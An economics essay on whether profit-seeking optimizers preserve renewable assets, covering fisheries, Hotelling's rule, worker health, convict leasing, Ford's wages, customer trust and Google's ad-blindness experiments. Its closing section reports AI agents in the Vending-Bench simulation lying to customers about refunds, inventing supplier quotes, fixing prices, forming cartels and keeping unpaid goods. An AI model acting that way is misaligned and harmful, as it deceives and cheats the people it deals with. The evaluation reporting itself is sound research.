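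This protection can weaken if the price rises along with the cost. Fraser and colleagues describe research on species that buyers value for being rare, such as some wild birds, where growing scarcity makes hunting the remaining animals more rewarding. The protection can also weaken if hunting gets cheaper, so an owner who became more capable but no more patient would leave fewer fish. If better search methods cut the cost of fishing in the lake to a tenth, the owner of the slow-growing species would keep about 19 tonnes instead of 163.

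Equipment matters too, because a whaling ship has little other use. Once a company owns one, another season costs only fuel and crew. Cherfas describes how Japan bought up the fleets of countries that were leaving the trade and could keep hunting longer than a buyer of new ships. Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, showed that irreversible investments do not change the best sustained yield in the long run. Such investments can still matter for a stock that is already small.

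### Where the stock starts and what else the land could earn

Killing 100,000 whales at once would also ruin the price of whale products. An owner who expects this spreads the sales over many years, so the size of the initial stock matters. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied an owner whose profit is not simply proportional to the catch. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. Suppose the market will take 10 tonnes of the slow-growing fish a year and pay nothing for more. A stock of 500 tonnes grows by 12.5 tonnes a year, so it can meet that demand forever, and the owner has no reason to catch more at any discount rate.

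Many species have a minimum viable stock, below which the population shrinks even if nobody hunts it. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that for such species, a sole owner who begins with a small enough stock does best by harvesting it to extinction, whatever the discount rate. An optimizer that takes over a badly depleted fishery might therefore harvest it to extinction, even if it would have preserved the same fishery in good condition.

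Landowners can also earn money by using wildlife habitat for something else. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) extended Clark's model to species such as elephants, treating them as one asset among many. In Fraser and colleagues' summary, a species is kept at the level where its return equals the discount rate. An owner who can earn more from cattle has a reason to clear the elephants' habitat, even if hunting elephants is expensive. Swanson concluded that, without intervention, only species that are both valuable to people and quick to grow are likely to survive.

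Increasing the income from living animals can reverse the decision. Hunters had almost wiped out the vicuña, a relative of the llama in the high Andes, when local communities received the right to shear the animals and sell the fibre. A live vicuña then brought in money at each shearing, and the population recovered.

### Stocks that do not regrow

Oil in the ground does not grow, so g is zero, and a barrel left there earns a return only if it will sell for more later. If the profit on one more barrel rises by less than r a year, the owner does better to sell now and invest the money; if it rises by more, it is better to wait. Under the best plan, the profit on the last barrel sold each year therefore rises at exactly the rate r. The economist Howard Hotelling derived this result in 1931, and it is now called *Hotelling's rule*.

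How fast the stock disappears then depends on the seller's patience. Suppose a sole seller pumps oil at no cost and earns yearly revenue that grows with the square root of the amount sold. The extra revenue from one more barrel is proportional to one over that square root. For it to rise by a factor of 1 + r each year, sales must fall each year by a factor of (1 + r)². The seller achieves this by selling the same fraction of the remaining oil every year. At r = 0.1 the fraction is about 17 percent, and half the oil is gone within four years. At r = 0.01 it is about 2 percent, and half is gone in 35 years. In both cases the stock runs down toward zero.

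As the discount rate r falls, the fishery owner therefore settles at a higher permanent stock, while the oil owner only takes longer to run out. A slow-growing species lies between the two. If whale prices rise by 3 percent a year and the whales multiply by 4 percent, a live whale earns about 7 percent, and an owner with a discount rate of 6 percent keeps it. Once prices stop rising, the same owner would begin to sell. *Economics of Environment*, a short University of Houston radio essay, credits Hotelling with the arithmetic by which exterminating the blue whale is profitable.

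### Thresholds that nobody knows exactly

An owner rarely knows the minimum viable stock. For the fast-growing species described earlier, an impatient owner with a discount rate of 0.4 would keep 250 tonnes if there were no collapse threshold. Suppose instead that the fish die out if the stock falls below a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300 tonnes.

The owner would stop fishing when the stock fell to 300 tonnes. Future catches from a stock of that size are worth about 420 tonnes today. Catching one more tonne would add a 1 in 300 chance of losing all of them, an expected loss of 1.4 tonnes for a gain of one. Because the threshold is uncertain, the owner would keep 50 more tonnes than they otherwise would.

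A more capable optimizer might estimate the threshold better. If it found that the threshold was 100 tonnes, it would no longer need a safety margin and would fish down to 250. If it found that the threshold was 280, it would stop there, while an owner unaware of any threshold would fish down to 250 and lose the whole stock. Better knowledge makes an accidental collapse less likely, but it also leads the optimizer to catch the extra fish it would have left in the lake out of caution.

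Owners who expect to learn more have another reason to wait, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open. Economists call this benefit *option value*. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a wetland that is expensive to restore once drained and later turns out to be worth more than anyone thought. A profit-maximizing owner would count this option value only to the extent that the discovery could raise profits.

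### AI agents that harvest alone

Everything above assumes an owner who can work out the best plan and stick to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do this. In its sustainability test, a model manages a field of potatoes. At every step it reads how many potatoes are growing and replies with a whole number to harvest for a reward. According to the prompt, potatoes left in the ground regrow, an empty field stays empty, and the field can hold a limited number. The model's instructions are to keep harvests steady and get the best possible rewards. The prompt gives no end date, so the model has no final step at which to harvest everything.

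The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps each. Both did worse than they could have. One harvested so much that it slowed the field's regrowth, though it never emptied the field. The other let the field fill up and then harvested too little, often cycling needlessly through the same amounts.

A log from one GPT-4o mini trial shows how much the second mistake can reduce the harvest. Around step 35, the potatoes left after a harvest grew back by about 40 percent. By the end, the field was refilling to 20 units after every harvest, while the model cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units. If the same growth rate holds for a fuller field, the model could have taken 5 units at every step instead of the 3 it averaged, since the 15 left behind would have grown back to 20.

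Impatience could explain the overharvesting, but no discount rate explains the underharvesting, because an owner who can harvest for free gains nothing by leaving a field too full to grow. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, but did not test, that the models were copying the pattern of their own recent answers, which they call self-imitation drift.

In another of their tests, a model divides 10 units a step between two objectives. The reward for each further unit of an objective shrinks as its total grows, so a balanced split is best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with balanced splits, then drifted away from them, and from step 11 gave all 10 units to one objective. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Both objectives counted toward the reward, so the model neglected part of its goal. Adding a hint about balance to the prompt helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

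The paper contains no total scores. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would hide the failures, which begin at a different step in each run and are diluted by the successful runs. That is a fair reason to publish the logs, but the lack of scores makes it hard to judge how much the models lost overall. The post reports no results for newer models.

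*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives newer systems a related task in a game called Ecosphere, where a single agent stocks an ecosystem and has to work out how its species eat, compete and pollute. For example, prey cannot be caught once fewer than five remain, and a single newt eats enough shrimp for the snails to survive. Each player has five episodes. In its best episode, the best human scored 85.0 on a normalised scale. The models' best-episode scores, averaged across trials and each in its best setup, were 80.1 for Claude Opus 5, 79.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, 77.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73.0 for Kimi K3. Averaged over all five episodes, the human scored 59.7, Opus 5.5 scored 57.8 and Opus 5 scored only 35.4.

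These agents learn an unfamiliar ecosystem about as well as a strong human player, which makes it more plausible that a capable optimizer could estimate a growth rate or a threshold. But they stock the ecosystem rather than harvest from it, so their scores don't show whether an agent would give up part of today's catch for more later. The best-known simulated fishery, in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), involves harvesting, but several agents share the stock, so it tests cooperation as well as foresight. A direct test of F′(x) = r would need to vary a stock's growth rate against the weight on later rewards, and neither BioBlue nor Ecosphere does this.

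## Worker health: the return on it and the cost of replacement

Workers' health, like a stock of fish, renews itself. A tired cook recovers over a weekend, but health declines when an employer demands more than rest can restore. Long hours, a fast pace and hazards such as fumes or hot oil wear it down. Worn-out workers produce less, so an employer interested only in profit has some reason to hold back, as the owner of a fishery does. But the employer can usually hire replacements, which weakens that reason.

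### Hours and output in the munitions factories

In 1914 the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war supplies, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. The next year the Ministry of Munitions set up a committee on workers' health. Its investigators, among them the physiologist Horace Vernon, took figures for hours and output from the factories' wage records, without the workers knowing. Most workers earned piece rates, so the factories had good reason to count output carefully.

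Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reexamined these records. His main data set has 122 weekly observations on four groups: 100 women and 56 men who shaped parts for fuses, 40 women who cut screw threads, and 15 youths who bored caps. Each observation gives a group's average hours in one week, which range from 24 to 72.5, and an index of its output. Pencavel estimated how output changed with hours, giving each group its own base level of output and letting the relationship change shape at 49 hours.

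Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours, as it would if effort per hour stayed constant. Above 49, each extra hour added less than the one before, and at about 63 hours an extra hour added nothing. The table shows what his estimates imply, in units of the output of one hour in a short week.

| Weekly hours | Output added by one more hour | Total output above the 49-hour level |
|---|---|---|
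| 49 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 56 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 63 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 70 | −0.5 | 5.1 |

A group that worked 70 hours produced about as much as one that worked 56. Few observations are above 63 hours, so it is more certain that output levels off than that it falls. At the same weekly hours, output was about ten percent lower in weeks without Sunday off, and Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days. When he accounts for Sunday work separately, output peaks at 68 hours instead of 63, so the missing rest day explains part of the harm that long weeks seem to do.

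The figures probably understate fatigue, because they leave out workers who were too ill to come in and people may push through exhaustion in a war. They also cover only harm that lowers output. Women who alternated weeks of day and night shifts produced at least as much at night as by day, so an employer who cared only about output would keep the night shift however much the women disliked it. The explosives turned some workers' skin yellow, and output records from 1916 would miss any illness that appeared decades later.

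These estimates compare hours and output in the same week, so even an employer with a one-week horizon had a reason to stop at 63 hours. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, also examined neighboring weeks. He hypothesized that a long week leaves too little time to recover and so lowers later output too. If so, health is a stock that carries over between weeks, and the best hours depend on how much the employer values later output. Suppose each extra hour also reduced output in later weeks by half of what a fully productive hour adds. An employer who counted those weeks in full would stop at 56 hours, where an extra hour adds only that much in the current week. Leaving wages aside, the same employer would go below 49 hours only if each extra hour reduced later output by at least as much as a fully productive hour adds.

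Many employers went well past 63 hours a week. A survey of eight armaments factories in early 1916 found more than a third of the men aged 41 and over working 70 to 100 hours. Impatience can't explain this, because a shorter week would have produced as much in that same week and saved on heat, light and supervision. Pencavel cites the economist John Hicks, who thought it had probably never occurred to most employers that they could shorten hours without losing output. There was already evidence that they could. In 1893 William Mather had cut the week at the Salford Iron Works from 53 hours to 48 and declared it a success, but most private employers found reasons to doubt him, and the 48-hour week took another 25 years to become standard in British industry. An employer who was no more patient but better at experimenting would have given the munition workers shorter hours.

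### The cap on the loss

The factories gained nothing from exhausting workers beyond 63 hours a week. The harder case is when overwork is profitable for a while. Suppose the café's manager can put the head cook on double shifts for the summer. This saves G = 50, in hundreds of dollars, but leaves the cook with a bad back that lowers profit by L = 20 in every later year. By the same threshold as for the stale ingredients, a manager with γ of at least 0.714 would refuse.

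But the manager could also dismiss the cook in the autumn and hire an equally good one. Let R be the replacement cost, which is everything the café pays to find and train the new cook. Exhausting the cook can never cost the café more than R, because paying R ends the loss. The manager therefore preserves the cook's health only if

G ≤ min(R, γL/(1 − γ)).

At R = 40, the double shifts gain 50 and cost at most 40, so the manager gains from wearing out the cook at any discount factor. Patience can even strengthen this incentive. If the manager can wear out a new cook every year in the same way, it gains 10 a year indefinitely, which is worth 20 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.9.

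At R = 60 the cap is higher than the gain, and the old threshold of 0.714 applies again, provided the café pays R at once. If the café pays a year later, the manager counts the cost as 60γ and refuses the double shifts only if γ is at least 50/60, about 0.833.

The shadow price of one cook's health can't exceed what it costs the café to get the same health by hiring someone else. It doesn't include the cook's own loss, so a ruined back might cost the cook 500 over a lifetime while the café still loses only 40. Requiring the café to pay compensation for the injury would work like a higher R, and so would a shortage of cooks.

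### Owned and leased labor in the American South

Two systems of forced labor in the American South differed in what a worker's death cost whoever profited from the work. A slaveholder who worked an enslaved person to death lost that person's market price. After the Civil War, Southern states hired out prisoners to private companies under convict leasing. According to *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South* (Muller, 2018), lessees in Georgia paid the state for a fixed number of inmates and bore the costs of housing, feeding, clothing and guarding them. By 1880 more than 90 percent of Georgia's convicts were Black, and the state imprisoned Black people at over 12 times the rate of whites.

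The main comparative history is Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* (1996). The title comes from an 1883 remark by a Southerner, who said that slaveholders could afford to look after a good worker, whereas nobody owned the convicts. The remark makes slavery sound kinder than it was, since a purchase price gave a slaveholder a reason to keep people alive and able to work, but no reason to give them anything more. It is still a fair statement of the replacement argument. Brinkley (1999), an economist who reviewed the book, makes the same point in general terms: if an asset costs nothing to replace, money spent on maintaining it only lowers profit. In the café's notation, R = 0, and any G above zero is enough.

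Brinkley reports that leased convicts in Alabama died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing, and that a quarter of all Black leased convicts died in 1873. The Equal Justice Initiative, in *Convict Leasing*, cites an 1887 Mississippi grand jury, which found that more than 20 percent of the workers on one contract were dead or seriously ill within six months. According to *Convict Leasing in the South*, on the history site Who Built America?, when a convict died, the lessee rented another. For much of the period Arkansas paid companies to take its prisoners, and its camps were notorious for their brutality, although Brinkley attributes the brutality to the lack of any state inspection.

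This evidence doesn't come from a controlled comparison of owned and leased workers. Most enslaved people worked on farms, while Georgia's convicts worked mainly in industry. By the 1880s nearly all of Alabama's convicts worked in coal mines, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*, and mining is dangerous for anybody. The ten-to-one ratio compares leased convicts with other prisoners, so it doesn't show that fewer enslaved people would have died doing the same work. The lessees and the states also had motives other than the profit from each worker. Mancini describes leasing as a means of racial subordination, and one large coal and iron company in Tennessee admitted that it used convicts mainly to break strikes.

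Short horizons could also have produced the neglect. Leases and sentences ended, and a review of Mancini's book in Prison Legal News notes that many camps moved several times a year, so a decent bunkhouse would have had little time to pay for itself. Two facts suggest that the ease of replacing workers mattered more. Muller finds that landowners in the old plantation counties often stepped in to keep their own accused workers out of the lease system. They worried constantly about finding enough labor and had to replace any worker sent to the penitentiary. When leasing ended, the states put convicts on public chain gangs, where, Brinkley writes, their lives changed little. A state outlasts any lessee, so conditions should have improved if short horizons had been the main problem, but a state could replace a dead prisoner as easily as a lessee could.

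Mancini argues that rising lease prices and economic decline ended convict leasing, and that moral opposition played a distinctly minor part. Brinkley agrees that companies lost interest once convicts cost about as much as free workers. Higher prices gave companies a reason to stop leasing, but did not make them take better care of the convicts they leased. In the model, this is because a lessee paid no more rent for a new convict than for the one who had died, so R stayed near zero even as rents rose.

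### Workers who can leave

A free worker who is badly treated can quit, so an employer who pays R each time somebody quits has a reason to treat workers better. The freedom to quit also weakens the employer's reason to invest in workers, as the economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964). Becker distinguished general skills, which make a worker more productive at many firms, from firm-specific skills, which are worth more at the firm that provided them. He also applied the distinction to health, and mentioned medical examinations and the avoidance of dangerous work as investments a firm might make.

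Suppose the café could spend 10 on physiotherapy that makes the cook's work worth 4 more each year. A healthy back is just as useful in other kitchens, so rival cafés would be willing to pay the cook up to 4 more a year. The café has to match them or lose the cook. Either way the cook gets the return, so a profit-maximizing café would not spend the 10. The cook might pay instead, perhaps by accepting a lower wage for a time, but only if the cook could afford it and understood what the treatment was worth.

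The result is different if the improvement is worth 4 only in this café, say because it lets the cook keep using knowledge of its menu and suppliers that no rival needs. Rivals won't bid for that, so the café can keep some of the return. Becker expected firm and worker to share both the cost and the return of such investments, since either can hurt the other by ending the relationship. Such skills also raise R, because a new hire doesn't have them. So, on this argument, a profit-seeking employer has most reason to protect the health of workers who know things that are useful only there, and little reason to protect a dishwasher's.

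Even where rivals don't push the wage up, the employer collects the return only while the worker stays. The yearly chance that the worker leaves, q, adds to the discount rate, r, just as the chance that a regular moved away did for the café. The physiotherapy returns 40 percent of its cost each year, so the café buys it only if r + q ≤ 0.4.

### Ford's five-dollar day

*Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that Ford's car plant near Detroit had an average of 13,623 workers in 1913 and hired 50,448 to keep that number, a turnover rate of 370 percent (q ≈ 3.7). Spread evenly, that means an average stay of about 100 days, so anything Ford spent on a worker's health would have had to pay for itself in little more than three months. On a typical day, a tenth of the workforce was absent.

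In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and raised minimum pay from about 2.34 dollars a day to 5 dollars for those who qualified. Workers had to be men over 22, later with six months' service, and investigators visited their homes to check that they lived respectably. The company expected the plan to cost 10 million dollars a year, half of its projected profit. The changes that followed were large:

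| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Workers absent on 6 October | 10% | 2.5% | – |
| Profit, millions of dollars | 27.1 | 31.8 | 40.3 |

Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70 percent, after adjusting for the season and the existing trend. Ford later called the plan one of the finest cost-cutting moves the company had ever made.

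Raff and Summers estimated that lower turnover covered only about 6 percent of the cost of the raise, or 19 percent on their most favorable figures. Most jobs at the plant took minutes to learn, and they put the cost of training a replacement at about a week's pay, or 30 dollars. After allowing for the recession, which may have caused up to half of the fall in turnover, the daily chance of losing a worker dropped by about 0.52 percentage points. That saved roughly 16 cents per worker per day, while the raise cost 2.66 dollars. They add that quitting probably hurt the company in other ways, such as uncertain staffing and, in the extreme, sabotage by workers on their way out.

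Most of the gain seems to have come from harder work. One production foreman recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so the foremen "simply turned up the speed of the lines". A skilled mechanic who had come from Dodge went back there because he was too tired after a day at Ford to read or go to a concert. A worker whose job pays twice what anyone else offers will put up with a great deal to keep it, so high pay can get people to work at a pace that wears them down faster. With R at 30 dollars, a speed-up that gained Ford 25 cents a day from each worker would have covered the cost of replacing that worker after 120 working days.

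Ford's five-dollar day plan meant the company could expect to keep each worker longer. At a turnover of 16 percent a year, an investment in a worker's health no longer had to pay for itself in three months. It needed to return only 16 percent a year above the interest rate. Raff and Summers don't report whether Ford's spending on health rose. The wage increase also coincided with the spread of the assembly line, so its effect on output is hard to isolate. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff (1988) later concluded that theories in which higher pay raises output explain the episode poorly. He argued that Ford was sharing profits because its workers might otherwise act together. On this account, Ford's workers were protected by the chance that they would all stop work at once, which would have cost Ford far more than 30 dollars a worker.

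### Satisfied workers and wellness programs

Two modern studies are often cited on opposite sides of the question of whether caring for workers pays. In *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?* (2011), the finance economist Alex Edmans calculated what an investor would have earned from 1984 to 2009 by holding the companies on a published list of the 100 best to work for in America and updating the portfolio whenever a new list came out. The list depends largely on a survey of the companies' own employees. After adjusting for four standard factors that explain stock returns, the portfolio beat the market by 3.5 percent a year and firms in the same industries by 2.1 percent.

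Edmans measured what happened after the list appeared, which largely addresses the objection that satisfaction might be a result of profit, since successful firms can afford to treat workers better. Investors already know about past success, so the share price should reflect it on the day the list appears. He found that the listed firms went on to announce better earnings than analysts expected. The design can't rule out a third factor, such as unusually good managers, that produces both contented staff and rising profits. Satisfaction also differs from health, because a firm can score well with high pay and interesting work and still keep its staff at their desks until midnight.

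The 3.5 percent measures how far the market underestimated the value of worker satisfaction, not the return on spending money on workers. If investors had valued satisfaction correctly from the start, the portfolio would have earned nothing extra, however profitable satisfaction was. This matters for what an optimizer would do, because a manager scored on the current year's share price would have received only part of the credit for a contented workforce, and less than one scored on profit over the following decade.

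*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif, 2019) reports a randomized test of spending on worker health, the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study. The researchers recruited nearly 5,000 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly chose 3,300 to be offered a health screening, a health questionnaire and activities such as stress management classes, with cash rewards and paid time off for taking part. The other 1,534 were a control group. After more than two years, employees in the program were more likely to have had a health screening, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, other healthy behavior, productivity or how healthy people said they were. The results were precise enough to rule out 84 percent of the earlier published estimates for medical spending and absence.

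Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence of cause than a stock portfolio, but on a narrower question. The program didn't measurably improve health, so we can't use the trial to estimate what an employer would earn from healthier workers. Screening and classes also don't change the hours, pace and hazards that wore down the munition workers. An employer could reasonably conclude from the trial that wellness programs of this kind are a poor investment and still find that a shorter work week is a good one.

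The trial also explained why earlier studies had been so encouraging. Employees who chose to take part already had lower medical spending and healthier habits in the year before the program began, so simply comparing participants with everyone else would have credited the program with those differences. Jones and colleagues point out that an employer might profit from this pattern. If a wellness program appeals mostly to healthy people, it can help a firm attract and keep them, which lowers the firm's medical bills without improving anyone's health. A patient optimizer told to maximize profit would have no reason to prefer making its workers healthier if it could recruit healthier ones for less.

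## Customer trust: repeat business, detection and the last sale

A manager can tell that a cook is worn out when the cook slows down, but a customer may never learn that a meal was made with stale ingredients. The pursuit of profit therefore protects customers only if they find out that the seller treated them badly and take their business elsewhere.

Economists treat a customer's trust as a stock of expected repeat business. A regular who trusts a café will come back many times and pay a little more for each meal than it costs to make. The trust is worth the present value of that extra money to the manager. The trust of a tourist who will never return is worth nothing to the manager, unless the tourist tells other people about the café.

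### The price of an honest meal

Suppose a meal costs the café 10 dollars to make with fresh ingredients and 6 dollars with stale ones, and customers can taste the difference only after they have paid. By cheating once, the manager keeps an extra 4 dollars and loses the customer. If the café charges P for a fresh meal, it then gives up P − 10 on every later visit. Honest cooking pays if (P − 10)/r ≥ 4, or

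P ≥ 10 + 4r,

where r is the discount rate between one visit and the next.

At a price of exactly 10 dollars, the café makes no profit on returning customers, so it loses nothing when one leaves, and the manager cheats however patient it is. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Customers who want good quality have to pay more than it costs to provide, so that the seller would lose future profit by cheating them.

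Such a premium attracts rivals. Klein and Leffler argued that competition would lead sellers to spend the premium on things that are worth little outside the business, such as a distinctive shopfront or brand advertising. This spending works like a deposit, because a café that cheats its customers and goes out of business loses what it spent on its sign.

Carl Shapiro reached the same price formula two years later, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, and explained the premium as a return on the money spent building a reputation. A new café has no reputation, so its first customers will pay only what a stale meal is worth, 6 dollars. An owner who serves them fresh food loses 4 dollars on each meal. The later premium of 4r a visit is the ordinary return on that 4 dollars.

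The premium an honest café needs depends mostly on how often customers come back. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it is less than one cent a meal for a customer who eats there every week and 40 cents for one who comes once a year. For a tourist who will never return, no premium is large enough. A profit-maximizing manager might therefore treat its regulars well and cheat everybody else, even though it applies the same discount rate to both.

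### Cheating that customers may not notice

The earlier calculation for the stale lot, with a gain G of 50 and a yearly loss L of 20, assumed that the regulars would find out. Let p be the probability that they do. The expected yearly loss is then pL, and the manager refuses the lot only if

γ ≥ G/(G + pL).

| Chance that customers notice | Lowest γ at which the manager stays honest | Highest discount rate |
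|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.909 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.962 | 4% |

The threshold is the same if the manager can cheat every year until someone notices. An honest café earns L = 20 a year from its regulars, worth L/(1 − γ) in total. A café that cheats earns an extra G = 50, or 70 a year, but each year it has a chance p of losing the regulars for good, so its total worth is (L + G)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating exactly when γ is at least G/(G + pL). With p at 0.25 and γ at 0.95, the honest café is worth 400 and the cheating one about 243. At γ = 0.85, the honest café is worth about 133 and the cheating one about 193.

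Much depends on whether customers get one chance to notice or many. Suppose the manager buys the stale lot once, and customers have a 25 percent chance of finding out in each later year. The threshold for γ is then 0.8, a discount rate of 25 percent, compared with 0.909 if the regulars either notice at once or never do. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this yearly risk of discovery costs the manager 350 in present value, nearly as much as the 400 that immediate discovery would cost. Delayed discovery therefore reduces the loss only a little for a patient seller, but much more for an impatient one.

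If regulars sometimes fall ill for other reasons and mistakenly blame the café, an honest manager also loses them with some probability q. Dishonesty then raises the chance of losing them by only p − q. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.909 to 0.926.

An average detection probability p of 0.25 can also mean that a quarter of the regulars always taste stale food and the rest never do. A manager that can tell them apart can serve fresh food to the first group and stale food to the second. Because p is zero for the second group, no discount factor would make the manager serve them fresh food. Learning which customers can taste stale food would therefore make this manager less honest, even though its patience stayed the same.

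### What eBay sellers lose, and what they do before they leave

On online marketplaces such as eBay, buyers rate sellers and later buyers can read the ratings. A cheated buyer who will never return can therefore reduce a seller's future income, which gives the seller a reason to keep the trust of one-time customers.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sales grew by 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. If both rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller who had been selling 100 items a week would be selling about 163 a week without the negative rating and about 43 with it.

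Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first and arrived 25 percent faster. The model's explanation is that a seller has less to lose after the first negative rating, and so has less reason to pack carefully or answer messages. There may be other explanations, for instance that buyers complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. One would expect this from sellers who know they are about to quit, because, like the café manager with a closing date, they have no later sales to lose. But an innocent seller who falls ill, ships late, collects bad ratings and gives up could produce the same record. The timing of the ratings therefore doesn't show whether a seller planned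 a last round of careless sales or was driven out.

An owner who can sell the business along with its name has less reason to cheat customers before leaving. The buyer of a well-loved café pays for the regulars, so an owner who ruins their trust in the last year gets a lower price, provided the buyer can tell how much trust is left.

### How Google measured the cost of one more ad

A search company faces a choice similar to the café's when it decides how many ads to show. One more ad brings in clicks today, but if the ads are poor, users gradually learn to skip them, and every later ad earns less. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search ads group measured this learning. The paper calls a decrease in users' willingness to interact with ads *ads blindness* and an increase *ads sightedness*.

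Technology companies usually decide such questions with an A/B test. They show a new version, B, to a random group of users, keep another group on the current version, A, and compare the results. Most tests last days or weeks, and an extra ad tends to look good in them. Running the test longer doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the direct effect of the extra ad is often much larger than the effect of what users learn, and it shifts with the season and other changes to the system. Even small shifts can hide the effect of learning. Hohnhold and colleagues tried to correct for these shifts with statistical models and found it basically impossible, so they changed the experiment's design.

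The design follows groups of cookies, the small files by which a website recognizes a browser, through three periods.

1. In the first period, both groups see version A, which lets the researchers check that the groups behave alike.
2. In the second, one group sees version B while the other stays on A. This usually lasts about three months.
3. In the third, both groups see version A again. Because the pages are now identical, any remaining difference in behavior comes from what the first group learned from version B.

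The drawback is that this method gives an answer only after the treatment ends. The experiment therefore adds another group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of cookies that nearly always sees A. Users in this group see B for one day only. On that day they see the same page as the long-exposed users, so the difference between the two groups shows how much the long-exposed users have learned so far.

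In ten experiments with different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it settled. The curve had roughly the same shape each time, with one common rate of learning. The quality of the ads users had seen predicted where their willingness to click would settle. The effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict.

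A calculation with invented numbers shows why a short test misleads even a patient company. Suppose an extra ad raises yearly revenue by g = 4 percent at once, and users' learning eventually lowers it by ℓ = 6 percent. They learn at a rate λ of 4 a year, which means they are about 63 percent of the way to their new habits after three months. Adding up the discounted effects, the company should refuse the ad if

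g ≤ ℓλ/(r + λ).

With these numbers, the company should refuse at any discount rate up to 200 percent a year. But a two-week test still shows a gain of about 3 percent, because by then users have learned only enough to cost 0.9 percent. A company that relied on two-week tests would act as if it were extremely impatient, however patient it actually was. The employers in the munitions factories made a similar mistake by not testing whether shorter weeks would lower output.

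Google used the measurements in 2011 to change how it ranks ads. The new ranking function accounted for the long-run effect of showing each ad, which gave more weight to how satisfied users were after they clicked. The researchers also added the long-run effect to the score Google's ads group used to judge its experiments. They found strong learning effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

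This is an unusually clear case of a firm internalizing an attribute. Google was still trying to make money from ads, and nothing suggests that it became more patient. It learned the size of a delayed cost and then took that cost into account. The evidence calls for some caution because all three researchers worked in the ads group and their account gives no revenue figures. But they did check their method by running negative controls, and they found that stronger treatments produced stronger learning.

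Google had no reason to cut ads further than its revenue justified. A user who would prefer no ads still saw about half as many as before, a shortfall like the one in the café when a patient manager stops at 2,500 units of trust. The researchers acknowledge that experiments on users also can't detect how a change affects advertisers or the publishers of other websites, so those effects went unmeasured.

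Annoying users does not always cost a company money, either. Huang and colleagues (2018) varied the number of audio ads on Pandora, an internet radio service, over 21 months. Listeners who heard more ads spent fewer hours on the service, but some of them switched to a paid subscription. When a company sells an ad-free subscription, the revenue from new subscribers reduces L and could even make it negative.

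### AI agents that run a vending machine

Google's managers were human, whereas the best-known evidence on how AI systems treat customers over a long period comes from a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine with a fee of 2 dollars a day. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash.

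The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts one simulated year, and the score is the agent's bank balance at the end. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

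The table lists some of the models Andon Labs tested in 2026, in order of testing. It gives each model's average balance in the solo version and the conduct Andon Labs reported from either version.

| Model | Final balance, dollars | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,018 | lied to customers about refunds, lied to suppliers, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | invented quotes in supplier negotiations, paid no refunds |
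| Claude Opus 4.8 | below Opus 4.7 | fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | below Opus 4.7 | lied to a supplier, started price cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | ignored refund requests, invented supplier bids, broke truces |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |

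The last three results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026). GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance, at $15,515.

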